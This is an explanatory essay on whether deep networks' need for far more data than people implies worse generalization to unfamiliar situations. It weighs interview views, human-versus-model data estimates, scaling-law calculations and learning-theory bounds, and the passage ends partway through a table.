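# Does needing more data mean generalizing worse? Sample inefficiency and unfamiliar situations in deep learning

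## The question, the terms and the two positions

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a neural network, a program with up to trillions of adjustable numbers called weights, learns a skill from examples. Chatbots, image recognition and driverless cars all depend on it. Networks usually need far more examples than a person does to reach the same skill, and researchers disagree about what that means. Some think that a system that needs so much data must be relying on close matches to what it has already seen, and will do badly where no close match exists. Others think the need for data is only a practical requirement, which a developer with enough data and computing power can meet.

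Both positions can cite driving as evidence. The podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. At 30 miles an hour, that is 600 miles. Waymo's driverless taxis, which run in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which Waymo equates to over 300 human lifetimes of driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also reports tens of billions of miles in simulation, where engineers look for rare events before a car encounters one on the road. (These figures count miles driven, not training examples, and the teenager also has some 16 years of experience seeing and moving around.) Yet Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would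 have had over the same distance in its operating areas.

The system needed more practice than a person does but became a safer driver, at least in cities that the company maps in detail beforehand. The crash figures do not measure how well it would drive in an unmapped town with different road customs. A person who learned to drive in Phoenix can rent a car and drive in Lisbon, and the dispute is about whether systems that need more data are worse at handling that kind of change.

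### The terms

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If one student passes a driving test after 20 hours of practice and another after 60, the first is three times as sample-efficient on that test. This ratio means little unless we specify which data count and at which stage of learning, because the 20 hours exclude everything the student learned in childhood.

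Generalization is performance on cases that were not in the training data. Test cases are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different source. If a network learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs from one website, other photographs from that website are in-distribution, and pencil drawings of cats and dogs are OOD. A distribution shift is a difference between the training cases and the cases a system is used on.

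In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, distinguished three degrees of generalization by how unfamiliar the situation is. Local generalization is the ability to handle new cases from a known source, like the further photographs. Broad generalization is the ability to handle situations within one field of activity that the system's makers could not have foreseen. A robot that could walk into a random kitchen and make coffee would have it. Extreme generalization is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet credited humans and possibly other intelligent animals with extreme generalization, but did not credit any machine with it.

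Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. For example, training adjusts the model's weights to make "Paris" more likely to follow "The capital of France is". Reinforcement learning (RL) then builds skills by trial and reward. The model writes many solutions to a programming task, a checker runs them, and training makes the steps that led to working solutions more likely. In-context learning doesn't change the weights. A user pastes in ten customer complaints, each labeled with a category, and the model categorizes the eleventh in the same way. Sample efficiency can differ enormously between these stages. A model may need trillions of words of pretraining but then pick up a pattern from ten lines of input.

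### The deficit view

On the deficit view, the need for vast data shows a weakness in generalization that more data does not remove. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, said in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He was puzzled that the models of that time did very well on hard tests while their economic effect lagged. A model asked to fix a bug might also introduce a second one and then, when asked to fix that, bring back the first. His tentative explanation was that developers design RL tasks with the public tests in mind. If skills learned on those tasks carry over poorly to other work, test scores will overstate how useful the models are.

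Sutskever illustrated this with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves all the problems, memorizes the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Asked which would have the better career, Patel picked the second, and Sutskever agreed. Models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers gather every existing competition problem and then generate variations. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever could only answer that such people have "it".

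The story is persuasive because people who learn quickly tend to have wider ability. Chollet had warned against applying that kind of inference to machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have general learning ability, but a chess program need not have any. By the same reasoning, a link between slow learning and narrow skill in students is weak evidence for the same link in networks.

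Sutskever's better argument is that if people learn quickly and reliably even in fields that did not exist until recently, such as mathematics and coding, their advantage probably lies in the way they learn. Evolution did not prepare anyone for these fields by supplying a strong prior, or inductive bias, which is what a learner favours before it sees any data. He grants that such a prior may explain why people learn quickly in vision and movement. He recalled that at five he could already recognize cars well enough for driving, after a childhood spent mostly indoors.

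Old knowledge can still help in a new field, though. Video games are also recent, and *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay from 2026, describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who had people play a platform game after disguising the cues that players use to recognize objects, ladders and monsters. Masking the main object cues together raised the time to finish from under 2 minutes to over 20. Much of the players' speed had come from prior knowledge, whether innate or learned in childhood. People may also use such knowledge in mathematics, since the innate assumptions that Chollet lists include small numbers and elementary geometry. A weaker form of Sutskever's argument still holds: a learner that can apply old knowledge in a new field is generalizing well, wherever the knowledge came from.

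Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, often appears on the same side. In a later interview, Patel summarized him as saying, roughly, that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and computing, and specially built practice environments, to learn Excel or a web browser. Patel added that he did not know whether this was Sutton's own perspective, and it is only partly so. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, Sutton criticized the training method. "Gradient descent will not make you generalize well," he said, referring to the standard procedure that nudges the weights to reduce error. He argued that it finds some solution to the problems in the training data, but when several solutions would fit, nothing in the procedure favours the ones that carry over to new cases. Researchers then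 tinker until they find a network that transfers.

Sutton's argument doesn't depend on the quantity of data. On his account, a network could learn from very few examples and still learn the wrong solution. He also has a separate argument that does concern quantity, which he calls the big world hypothesis. He argues that the world is too large for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, so the system must keep learning from its own particular clients, colleagues and surroundings.

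### The cost view

On the cost view, models need more data than people do, but this does not limit the trained system. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, defended this view in Patel's *Dario Amodei* in February 2026. He agreed that there is a genuine puzzle, because models train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and people see far fewer words, but he guessed that it probably does not matter.

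One reason is that pretraining may be the wrong thing to compare with a human lifetime. A language model starts from random weights, whereas a newborn's brain already has regions wired to particular inputs and outputs. Amodei therefore places pretraining and RL somewhere between evolution and a person's lifetime learning, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, a model needs trillions of words partly to acquire what evolution has already given people.

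Patel disputes the evolutionary part of this in his own essay. The human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so evolution cannot have passed down anything like a trained network. A small inheritance could still be very useful, though, and Sutskever himself describes what evolution provided as a small amount of the most useful information. Patel's other objection is harder to answer. An educated person does not need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, yet models still need large numbers of expert examples for each new skill, even after pretraining.

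Amodei's second reason comes from the history of OpenAI's GPT models. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on about a billion words of fiction, and getting better at fiction did little to improve its predictions on other kinds of text. For GPT-2, the company collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the model began to generalize. He recalled giving a model a list of house prices and floor areas and watching it continue the pattern, much as if it were fitting a line, though it had never seen that exact list. He expects RL to follow the same course as developers move from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. Patel asked why anyone builds practice environments for particular office programs if models can learn as they work. Amodei answered that developers want breadth because it leads to general skill, and that no one is trying to cover each skill separately.

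The GPT example can support either position. Other kinds of text were out-of-distribution for GPT-1, but GPT-2's training data included many of them, and GPT-2 was also a larger model. Its better performance could mean that breadth taught it something general, or only that fewer tests were far from its training data. The house prices are better evidence of generalization because those numbers were new, but a line through a list of points is a very common pattern in text. Neither this recollection nor Sutskever's story of the alternating bugs is a controlled experiment, and each man runs a company whose strategy fits his answer.

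A more modest version of the cost view does not depend on any claim about unfamiliar cases. Patel thinks the inefficiency is real and perhaps deep, but questions whether it matters, since a developer trains a model once and spreads the expense over billions of sessions. Training can also include office tasks that are common. The important quantity is then coverage, the share of situations met in use that lie close to something in the training data. Patel doubts that coverage is enough for every job, and names software engineering as one that regularly involves problems far from the data.

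### Where a definition settles the matter

Part of the disagreement is about words, and Chollet's paper shows which part. He objected to judging machines by skill alone, because a developer with unlimited training data can "buy" any level of skill and so hide how poorly the system generalizes. He proposed instead to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In simplified form:

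intelligence = average over tasks of [ value × skill × expected value of ( generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ) ]

Value is the weight chosen for the task, and skill is the level the learner has to reach. The expected value averages over the courses of training that bring the learner to that level. The other terms are amounts of information, measured against the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program's information that the system has before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training, summed over the training steps. Generalization difficulty, between 0 and 1, is the share of the program's information still missing given both the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training cases perfectly. It is zero when doing well in training is enough to do well in the test.

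Take two learners that reach the same skill on a task with difficulty 0.5, each starting with priors of 0.2. One absorbs what it is shown at once and accrues experience of 0.3, so its ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1. The other needs the same facts many times over and accrues 2.3, which gives 0.5 ÷ 2.5, or 0.2. It scores a fifth as much, although both finished products handle the test equally well. (A raw word count is a poor stand-in for experience here. The formula does not penalize a learner for noise in its data, or for repetition after it has stopped learning.)

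Under this definition, needing more data means being less intelligent, and no experiment could show otherwise. But Chollet also separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces, which is frozen and put into use. The definition applies only to the learning system. Whether the skill program fails in unfamiliar situations remains a question of fact, and the answer matters more than the_definition when the program is used in a car or a weapon.

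Chollet did not present his definition of intelligence as the "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that skill-acquisition efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence can be reduced to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says the definition has the advantage of being hard to satisfy by adding training data, but warns that the puzzles based on it may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle.

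### Four claims to keep apart

Arguments about data and generalization tend to slide between four claims, each of which could be true while another is false.

The boldest claim is that sample efficiency and generalization are the same property. This is nearly right for in-distribution cases, since a learner that gets more new cases correct after a thousand examples will usually need fewer examples to reach a given accuracy. For OOD cases, one clear counterexample would refute the claim, such as two learners that need very different amounts of data but perform equally well on unfamiliar tests. Finding that many kinds of learner rank in the same order on both measures would support it.

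Even a perfect match of that sort might only reflect a common cause, some trait that makes the learner both need more data and handle unfamiliar situations poorly. An intervention can test this: the common-cause claim gains support if changes that reduce a network's data needs also raise its OOD performance, with the data held fixed, and loses support if OOD performance stays the same. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes most of the gap to unequal priors, small models trained on enormous datasets, and unfair comparisons. Any part of the gap due to unfair comparisons would imply nothing about unfamiliar cases. In a reply to the essay, the researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a fairer comparison, in which a general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, then 30 hours in a car. He holds that no existing algorithm would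 become a competent driver this way. The essay's author gave about 60 percent odds that a much larger version of an existing RL system could match human drivers, but allowed it around two years of varied driving, which is a far easier test.

A separate question is whether the deficit, meaning how much worse models do than people on unfamiliar cases, shrinks with more data. Falling out-of-distribution (OOD) error would be evidence that it does, provided the test cases stay as far from the training data as before. If the improvement disappears once experimenters remove every test case that resembles the newly added data, then the new data only extended the range of cases the training set covers.

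A deficit could shrink as data grows and still persist at any amount of data, because error can fall steadily towards a floor well above the human level. Evidence for persistence would be OOD error that levels off while in-distribution error keeps dropping. A continued fall to human level would be evidence against it. No experiment can test every amount of data, so the strongest experimental evidence would be a plateau across several tenfold increases, and going further would take a theoretical reason of the kind Sutton gives. Sutskever seems to believe that some deficit would persist. He told Patel that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming everything, and *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) quotes his follow-up that something important "will continue to be missing".

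The deficit view requires the deficit in generalization to persist. Models' need for more data is evidence for that view only if the need and the deficit also share a cause. Sutton could be right that the deficit persists even if the data gap is irrelevant. Amodei's position requires that there be no lasting deficit, or only one too small to matter, while Patel's commercial argument requires only coverage.

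The first question is how large the data gap is, since part of it may be an artefact of what one counts. The next is what learning theory lets us infer from a need for many examples. Before reading a high score as generalization, researchers have to rule out recall of the training data and shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training cases but rely on a feature that does not hold elsewhere. They can then give people and networks the same data, add data and measure OOD error, or improve efficiency and see whether generalization improves too. A separate test is how fast trained models learn something new, and recent mathematical results help show whether these models can go beyond what they were shown. The last question is practical, because a system with very broad coverage might be dangerously competent even if the deficit never closes.

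## Measuring how much more data networks need than people

Words are the easiest way to count the data that people and models learn from. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that is 11.7 million words a year and about 210 million by age 18. He estimates that leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the difference "close to a million fold".

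A ratio of a million would take about 200 trillion tokens, which is a guess about models whose developers don't publish their totals. Published totals are lower. *CypherTurn* (2026), a paper on database queries, lists 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2 and 28.5 trillion for GLM-5, which came out in February 2026. Dividing these by 210 million gives ratios between 70,000 and 136,000.

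The human figure is also uncertain. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, uses an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. That adds up to 24 to 84 million words by age 12, and GLM-5's training data is 1.2 million times larger than the low end. Patel's yearly figure is well above the yearly range but close to the one in *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?*. This linguistics paper takes 3,600 words an hour from recordings of children, assumes eight hours a day, and arrives at 42 million words between the ages of one and five. According to Warstadt and colleagues, the amount of speech addressed to children also varies by a factor of ten or more between cultures and social groups. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling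 in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives 10 to 100 million words for young children and 1 to 10 trillion for many current models, so the ratio could be between ten thousand and a million.

All of these ratios compare how much data people and models use, rather than how much they need. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, language datasets grow 3.7 times larger each year. The human count stays the same, so the ratio nearly quadruples every year, even though networks are not getting worse at learning. Developers add text because it improves the product. The resulting abilities also differ, since a model trained on 28.5 trillion tokens can answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry in many languages, which no 18-year-old can do. A proper count would include only the data a model had used by the time it matched a person at a specific skill.

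### Adding the senses

Children also learn by looking, touching and moving. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the main reply to arguments like Patel's, says that this makes comparing word counts unfair. When someone points at a striped horse and says "zebra", the child attaches the word to a category already built through years of looking. A model trained only on text has to work out what a zebra is from the words used around its name.

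The essay estimates how much data the eyes supply. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and measurements on guinea pigs suggest that a fibre carries about 10 bits a second. Because the two eyes see mostly the same things, the essay takes their combined rate to be 1.2 times that of one eye, or 12 million bits a second. By age 12, a child has been awake for 200 million seconds and has received 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of real information per token, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this estimate, the child has received 15 times as much data as a model trained on that text.

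Patel also includes the senses but estimates only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, far fewer than the models are trained on. His figure of 100 billion is about 260 tokens per waking second, whereas the essay's 12 million bits would be 3 million tokens per second. The estimates differ by a factor of over ten thousand because they treat repetition differently. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, calls the raw bit rate meaningless, since a person sitting in front of a screen sees almost the same thing from one second to the next. He says attempts to measure a picture's content usually come to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. The essay removes the predictable part of the text before comparing but, as it partly admits, leaves in much of the predictable part of vision, which favours its conclusion.

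Blind and deaf people provide a natural experiment. Patel points out that they have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. Gwern agrees about reasoning ability but thinks language skills often suffer. In the comments on the essay, Byrnes recalled that over 99 percent of the data reaching the brain is visual, but granted that the calculation is controversial. If he is right, people born blind lack nearly all of the supposed advantage in data, yet are about as capable as sighted people.

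This is good evidence that the number of bits does not explain human learning, but weaker evidence that sensory experience contributes little. A blind child learns by touch that objects are solid and stay where one leaves them. Children may be able to learn many of the same things through different senses, in which case losing one would do little harm. If the essay's guess is right that hearing, touch and balance together supply about as much data as sight, a blind child also still receives about half the usual amount.

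Byrnes added that anyone who counts what people see should also count the images in a model's training data. Many models now learn from both text and images, and the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing the two from early in pretraining.

### Evolution and replayed experience

Amodei's suggestion that pretraining does part of evolution's work would add another large amount of data to the human total. The size of the genome, which Patel raised in reply, limits that amount. The genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter holds 2 bits and the total is 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. This is a quarter of the figure Patel gives.

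Evolution shaped the genome over many generations of animals, but a newborn inherits only 6 billion bits of that experience. At 4 bits per token, that equals 1.5 billion tokens of text. Even with this added to a person's 210 million words, GLM-5 still has about 17,000 times more training data.

However, a short instruction can greatly reduce how much data a learner needs. Image networks often have a built-in rule that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the picture. With this rule, which takes a few lines of code, the network doesn't have to learn to recognize a cat separately in every corner. Patel himself thinks that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which measure how well a learner is doing. The essay suggests something similar about inborn drives such as curiosity. The size of the genome is therefore a poor guide to how much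 data a good inherited prior could save.

Some evidence suggests that such priors matter a lot. The video game study by Dubey and colleagues also tested an RL program on a smaller version of the game. Disguising objects and ladders had slowed people down but hardly affected the program, because it had never used those cues. One commenter on the essay cited a program with hand-written assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals, which learned simple Atari games almost as quickly as people do. Byrnes objected that this program did not use deep learning, so it could not explain a gap in deep learning. The commenter replied that it shows where human efficiency comes from, because an ordinary learning method does well once it has the right assumptions. Both points are sound, because nobody has shown that a deep network can acquire those assumptions from as little data as people need.

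The amount of data a system has used also depends on whether replayed and imagined experience count. The essay attributes part of the gap to model-based learning, in which a system learns to predict its surroundings and then practises in its own predictions. EfficientZero V2, a program of this kind, searches through imagined moves and studies its old games again, and it beats the average human score across a set of Atari games after about two hours of real play. Measured by real play alone, it learns as fast as a person, but it has had much more practice if imagined play is included.

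Byrnes thinks imagined play should count as experience when comparing brains with networks. A person who replays a conversation in his head is not paying attention to the room, so the replay replaces new experience rather than adding to the total. Another commenter asked whether the brain might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, but Byrnes does not find that plausible. The BabyLM organizers made the opposite choice and let competitors reread the same text without counting it again, partly because there is evidence that brains replay memories. That rule makes sense for a developer who is running out of text, but it is a poor way to compare how much people and networks learn from each exposure.

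The table divides GLM-5's 28.5 trillion tokens by several versions of the human count, treating a word as one token.

| What counts as the person's data | Amount, in tokens | GLM-5's data as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Words by age 12, range used by Warstadt and colleagues | 24–84 million | 340,000–1.2 million |
| Words by age 18, at Patel's rate | 210 million | 136,000 |
| The same words plus the whole genome | 1.7 billion | 17,000 |
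| Words and senses, at the 100 billion within Patel's range | 100 billion | 285 |
| Raw signals from the eyes by age 12 | 600 trillion | 1/21 |

### What a bigger network would save

The essay's remaining explanation is that the brain is much larger than the networks. It has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, or weight, which is a very rough assumption, the brain is about 15 times the rumoured size of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The difference is greater in cars, because the network has to fit on the vehicle. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion compressed parameters, which is less than a four-thousandth of the number of synapses in the brain. Larger networks learn more from each example, so a small one may need a huge amount of driving data to make up for its size.

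A scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs, allows an estimate of how much data size can save. The best-known one comes from the Chinchilla study, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for any model, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss due to limited model size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to the runs.

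Training compute is proportional to N × D. At the best split of a fixed compute budget, adding 1 percent to the size and taking 1 percent off the data does not change the loss. This happens when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. The size term is then β/α times the data term, so their sum is (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

Now let the network grow without limit. The size term disappears, and the data term can rise to take its place without any change in the loss. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that is now enough, then B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β, which gives

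D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the Chinchilla paper's constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the data needed falls by a factor of 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original runs from a chart and found that the software fitting the constants had stopped too early. Their corrected values, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, reduce the factor to 7.1. A brain-sized network, with 15 times more parameters, would cut the data by a factor of only 3.9. Patel concludes that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether".

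The formula treats size and data as independent, which is not quite true. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) show in *Skaling* that the formula becomes inaccurate when one is very large relative to the other, and they correct it by raising the sum of the two terms to a power k. Two models with equal loss still have equal sums, so the expression for the saving doesn't change. The paper's constants give a factor of 7.7 on one set of runs and 2.7 on another.

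The estimated saving in data depends more on the starting model than on the choice of constants. Patel assumes a model with the best balance of size and data, but developers often train small models for much longer than that because small models are cheaper to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the corrected formula implies that a network of unlimited size could reach the same loss with about 165 times less data, or 90 billion tokens. That is still over 400 times the number of words a person encounters by age 18, but much of the headline ratio comes from the commercial decision to train small models for longer.

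The calculation also assumes that the training recipe is fixed and that the model reads each token once. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) gave models only 200 million tokens, which happens to match Patel's human count, and let them reread the text. With the usual recipe, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million because it overfitted, learning accidents of the training text. So the usual recipe cannot achieve the saving that the formula predicts. They estimate that penalizing large weights much more strongly and averaging several networks together reduces the data needed by a factor of 5.17. Multiplying this by 7.1 gives a crude combined factor of about 37, far below 100,000.

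A more serious objection is that loss may be the wrong measure. One reader replied on Dwarkesh, Patel's website, that people would do far worse than language models at predicting the next token, so comparing the two by loss is unfair. Another wrote that a small fall in loss might bring a large jump in ability, including the ability to learn new things quickly. The formula can't rule this out, because it covers only the data needed to reach a given loss in pretraining.

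Byrnes accepts that treating the brain as a giant network gives a coherent explanation, but he does not believe it. He points out that brains keep learning throughout life and that cortical circuits look nothing like the layers of a language model. If he is right, we cannot use a formula fitted to language models to predict how much data a brain-sized system would need.

### The cost of the next skill

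Patel's objection about new skills sets pretraining aside and counts only what an already trained model needs to learn a new skill. He cites job listings at Mercor and Surge, which hire experts to produce training data. The companies want specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, and lawyers to write realistic securities filings. By his account, every skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write reference answers and grading guides. In RL, the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice.

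The amount of data a trained model needs to learn one more skill is better evidence about generalization than the overall ratio of its training data to a person's. That ratio partly reflects the need to start from random weights, the breadth of what the model learns and the developer's wish to keep running costs down, none of which shows how the finished system handles something new. A programmer who knows four languages learns a fifth quickly because most of the old knowledge carries over. If a model trained on millions of programs needs a large new set of examples to learn another language, little has carried over, and this is a failure of generalization. People's evolved head start doesn't explain the failure, since pretraining has already given the model its starting knowledge.

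The best measurement of this kind compares young children with small models. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) uses parents' reports on the vocabulary of 1,841 children in five datasets. Frank models the odds that a child says a given word as proportional to age raised to a power κ. If every hour of listening helped equally, κ would be 1, and doubling the child's age would double the odds. The estimates of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" a day after hearing it a few times at the zoo. Frank also trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and their κ stayed around 1. Each new stretch of data removed a constant proportion of the remaining error, and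 what the models already knew did not speed up their learning.

The result fits the deficit view, with some reservations. Children's brains and memories mature during these years, so part of the acceleration may come from maturation rather than from using old knowledge. Parents report what a child says, which also depends on how talkative the child has become. The models were also tiny by current standards. Frank notes that in-context learning tends to appear only with far more data than children get, so a large pretrained model might show the acceleration that his models did not.

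There are two objections to Patel's version. First, job listings show how much data companies buy, which may be more than a model needs. A company with millions of customers wants very few errors, and will keep hiring lawyers as long as the extra reliability pays for them. Kim and colleagues found that the default method used far more data than necessary when they further trained a pretrained model on mathematical text. With repeated passes and averaged networks, 4 billion tokens did better than 73 billion had under the default method, a more than 17-fold reduction in data. Second, people also need a lot of training for professional work. A person has to see more than three securities filings to learn to draft one, and a fair comparison would include law school.

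Defenders of the cost view can also point to in-context learning. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* observes that a leading model will often pick up a new notation from a single example, or use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading the manual once. Gwern thinks that in narrow, fair comparisons, networks learn from small amounts of data about as well as people do. But a notation is a small thing to learn. If a manual were enough for larger skills, companies would have much less reason to pay hundreds of experts for examples, unless the examples only add a final small improvement in reliability.

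Spending figures cannot distinguish between these explanations. A better test would choose one skill and one passing mark, take models with increasing amounts of pretraining, and count the examples each needs to reach that mark. If the count falls towards the number a trained person needs, the high marginal cost is temporary. If it levels off far above that number, the result would support the deficit view much more strongly than any ratio of total words can.

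## What learning theory allows one to infer from sample complexity

Theorists measure sample efficiency by sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a chosen accuracy with a chosen level of confidence. Their theorems about it support part of the cost view and part of the deficit view. Most of these theorems assume that training examples and test cases are independent draws from the same source.

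*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates the theory with a shopper who buys and tastes a sample of mangoes, then wants to pick good ones by colour and softness. Each feature is a number from 0 to 1, so every mango is a point on a square chart. A rule for picking mangoes marks part of the chart as good.

### The guarantee within one distribution

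Before tasting any mangoes, the learner has a list of |H| candidate rules, called the hypothesis class H. Assume that the true rule is on the list and that the learner picks any rule that agrees with all n mangoes in the sample. The learner could then pick a bad rule, one that is wrong about more than a fraction ε of all mangoes, because it agrees with the sample by chance.

A bad rule is right about a random mango with probability below 1 − ε. The chance that it is right about all n is therefore below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The list contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them passes is below |H| × e^(−εn). Requiring this to be no more than a small number δ, and taking logarithms, gives

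n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With this many examples the learner is "probably approximately correct" (PAC): with probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most ε.

Suppose the shopper wants an error of at most 0.01 with confidence 0.99, so that ε and δ are both 0.01 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6. One learner divides the chart into 1,000 tiles and labels each tile good or bad separately. Specifying one of its rules takes 1,000 bits, so ln|H| is 693 and the learner needs about 70,000 mangoes. Another learner considers only straight lines across the chart. Storing the three numbers that define a line, to ten digits each, takes about 100 bits, so ln|H| is 69 and about 7,400 mangoes are enough.

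If the true rule is that a mango is good when its softness exceeds 0.6, both learners can express it. The tile learner needs nearly ten times as much data to reach the same guarantee, but once both have reached it, the number of examples each needed makes no difference to how well it will do on the next mango from that market. Within one distribution, then, sample inefficiency doesn't imply worse generalization, provided the learner gets the data it needs.

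The less efficient learner can even end up more accurate. Suppose good mangoes are neither hard nor mushy, so they form a band across the middle of the chart. No single line separates them from the rest, so the line learner's error will level off well above zero however many mangoes it sees, while the tile learner will eventually find the band.

(The formula gives a number of examples that is always enough. Many learners need fewer, so a large number from the formula does not show that a learner is inefficient.)

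### Efficiency depends on how well the prior fits the task

A learner can give each rule h a weight P(h) before seeing data, with the weights adding up to 1, and then prefer the highest-weighted rule that fits the data. The term ln|H| then becomes ln(1/P(h)). As *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) explains, the textbook formula is the special case in which all the weights are equal.

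This means that learners with the same class of rules can differ in efficiency. If the tile learner gives the true rule a weight of 2^−100, it needs only 7,400 mangoes, though it can still express any of its 2^1000 rules. If it gives the true rule a weight of 2^−5000, it needs about 347,000. Since the weights add up to 1, a learner can give some rules more weight only by giving others less.

"No free lunch" theorems show in general that a learner is efficient only on tasks that suit its prior. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes David Wolpert's 1996 proof that all learners score 50 percent on cases they have not seen, averaged over every possible way of labeling cases as one of two kinds. In the tile example, if every labeling of the chart is equally likely, the labels of 999 tiles carry no information about the last one.

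In this sense a better way of learning is a better prior. Sutskever observes that people learn quickly even in fields as recent as coding, which in these terms means that the human prior suits many tasks that played no part in human evolution. The theorems don't rule that out, because real tasks are a tiny and unusual subset of all possible tasks. Goldblum and colleagues argue that data from real tasks tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program can produce them, and that neural networks are biased towards low complexity too.

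As evidence, Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data on airline delays and advertising clicks into the shape of images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned to predict the labels well enough for a mathematical bound to account for most of their accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues also found that GPT-3 assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and so did untrained language models with random weights.

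One prior can therefore serve many tasks. But the networks in the airline experiment trained on airline data before being tested on new airline cases. The paper distinguishes between a task that a learner cannot learn and a test case outside the learner's training distribution. Its results on shared structure concern tasks that each have their own training data.

### When the test cases come from somewhere else

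Suppose the first market sold only green mangoes, with colour scores below 0.5, and the shopper moves to a town where all the mangoes are brown. The tile learner has no data for the brown half of the chart, so its labels there are arbitrary. The line learner extends its line into that half. If the softness rule also holds for brown mangoes, the line learner will label them well, and the prior that made it efficient will also have helped it generalize.

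A different prior can have the opposite effect. Suppose the stalls in the first market put a red sticker on good mangoes, and a third learner chooses among only eight rules, all about stickers. By the PAC formula it needs about 670 mangoes, which makes it by far the most efficient of the three, but its rule is a shortcut that will fail in any town without that custom. So one cannot infer good or poor OOD performance from a learner's sample efficiency without knowing where that efficiency comes from.

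Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound for this situation. They call the distribution that supplies the training data the source and the one that supplies the test cases the target. Leaving out a correction for finite samples, the bound is

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + best joint error

Source error is how often the learner's rule is wrong on new cases from the source. The best joint error is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the class achieves. Any two rules in the class disagree on some fraction of source cases and some fraction of target cases. Half the divergence is the largest gap between these two fractions for any pair of rules.

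The bound follows from three facts. The learner's rule can be wrong on a target case only if the best joint rule is also wrong there or the two rules disagree. The rate at which they disagree on target cases is at most the rate at which they disagree on source cases plus half the divergence. They can disagree on a source case only when one of them is wrong about it.

The table works through invented numbers. It assumes, as in the PAC formula, that ten times more data cuts the source error tenfold.

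| Training data | Source error | Half the divergence | Best joint error | Bound on target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 1% | 20% | 3% | 24% |
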